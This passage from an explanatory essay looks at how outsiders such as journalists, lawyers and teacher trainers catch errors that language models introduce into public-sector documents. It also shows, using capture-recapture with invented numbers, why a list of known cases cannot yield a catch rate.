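Nearly all of these discoveries began with something an outsider could read. Anyone could question the New York chatbot, Norwegian officials had to publish their school plan for consultation, and prosecutors had to send their filings to the defense. Somebody leaked the Birmingham police report to the press. But when a caseworker uses a model to summarize a family's file, usually only the caseworker and perhaps a supervisor read the summary.

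An outsider must also be able to check the error. It is easy to look up whether a book exists or how a football match ended. It is much harder to show that a summary of the research on small schools was unfair when every study in it is real. Invented references are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, but they can still be a sign of a wider problem. After the Tromsø story broke, reporters found about 100 arithmetical errors in the city's documents and several pages that staff had copied from older research without saying so.

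To catch these errors, a reader has to know enough to be suspicious. The people who caught them included teacher trainers, a specialist in welfare law, a tenants' lawyer and the chair of a football supporters' group. Nobody had assigned them to check, and they mostly did so in the course of their own work. A small town whose plans attract no such readers has a weaker safeguard, whatever its policy on AI.

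Records laws help outsiders find the cause of an error. Without the appeal in Tromsø, the public would have had only PwC's account of what staff asked ChatGPT. But these laws help only if the records survive. The West Midlands officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so neither Cooke nor the committee could establish exactly what the Dutch had told him. Chats in a private account are even easier to lose than handwritten notes.

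Finally, outsiders need a way to publicize what they find without relying on the office that made the mistake. Rudge in Sydney and the lecturers in Tromsø went to the press. A Chinese lecturer who found an invented study in a district's plan could report it to the district or its superiors, or post about it online, though the post might be removed.

Even with a free press, this work takes a lot of labor. iTromsø published over 100 articles on the school plan and spent several person-years on them. It saved time by using its own language model to search thousands of pages of city documents. The model linked each answer to its source so that reporters could check it. This may be one of the more hopeful developments for local journalism, because software can do most of the tedious work of checking a list of references.

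### Why the known cases give no catch rate

A catch rate is the share of all failures that someone detects. Researchers can't calculate it from a list of known cases, because they also need the number of failures that nobody detected. If outsiders have caught ten failures, the total could be twelve or ten thousand.

Averaging the known delays also makes detection look faster than it is, because they come only from failures that somebody eventually found. The false match took 38 days to expose and New York's chatbot about five months. A false reference that had sat unnoticed in a city plan since 2023 would not be counted.

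Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, could in principle also estimate the number of hidden failures. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check how many are marked.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Auditors search a country's local governments and find 12 failures involving language models. Journalists search the same governments and find 10. Three failures are on both lists. The auditors therefore found 3 of the journalists' 10, or 30%. If they found 30% of all failures, their 12 must be 30% of the total:

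total = 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40

The two groups together found 12 + 10 − 3 = 19 different failures. That would leave 21 that neither found, so the combined catch rate would be 19 ÷ 40, or a little under half.

Even if the method suits the problem, the estimate is sensitive to chance. It would have been 60 if two failures had appeared on both lists instead of three, and 30 if four had.

A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes independent searches, meaning that a failure's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Auditors and journalists don't search independently. New York's comptroller deliberately retested answers that the press had already shown to be wrong. Suppose that two of the three shared failures in the example were on the auditors' list only because the auditors had read about them in a newspaper. Without those two, the auditors would have found 10 failures,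 one of them shared, and the estimate would be 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100. Copying increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

The two groups may also look in the same places. Both can find a chatbot on a big city's website more easily than a caseworker's private account. This again inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Specialization has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If auditors mostly look for wasted money and journalists for false statements, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough both groups are. If the original lists shared only one failure, the estimate would be 120. If they shared none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. Because one bias raises the estimate and the other lowers it, an analyst can't simply adjust it up or down.

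Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as one failure. New York's chatbot could count as one failure or as several hundred, one for each wrong answer, and that choice would greatly change the total.

Statisticians can reduce some of these problems by using more than two lists, such as complaints, court cases and data breach reports, and by estimating large cities and small towns separately. But adding lists won't help with failures that can't appear on any of them. If an official asks a chatbot on a personal phone whether a family qualifies for help, and wrongly turns the family away because of the answer, there may be nothing for an auditor, a journalist or a court to find.
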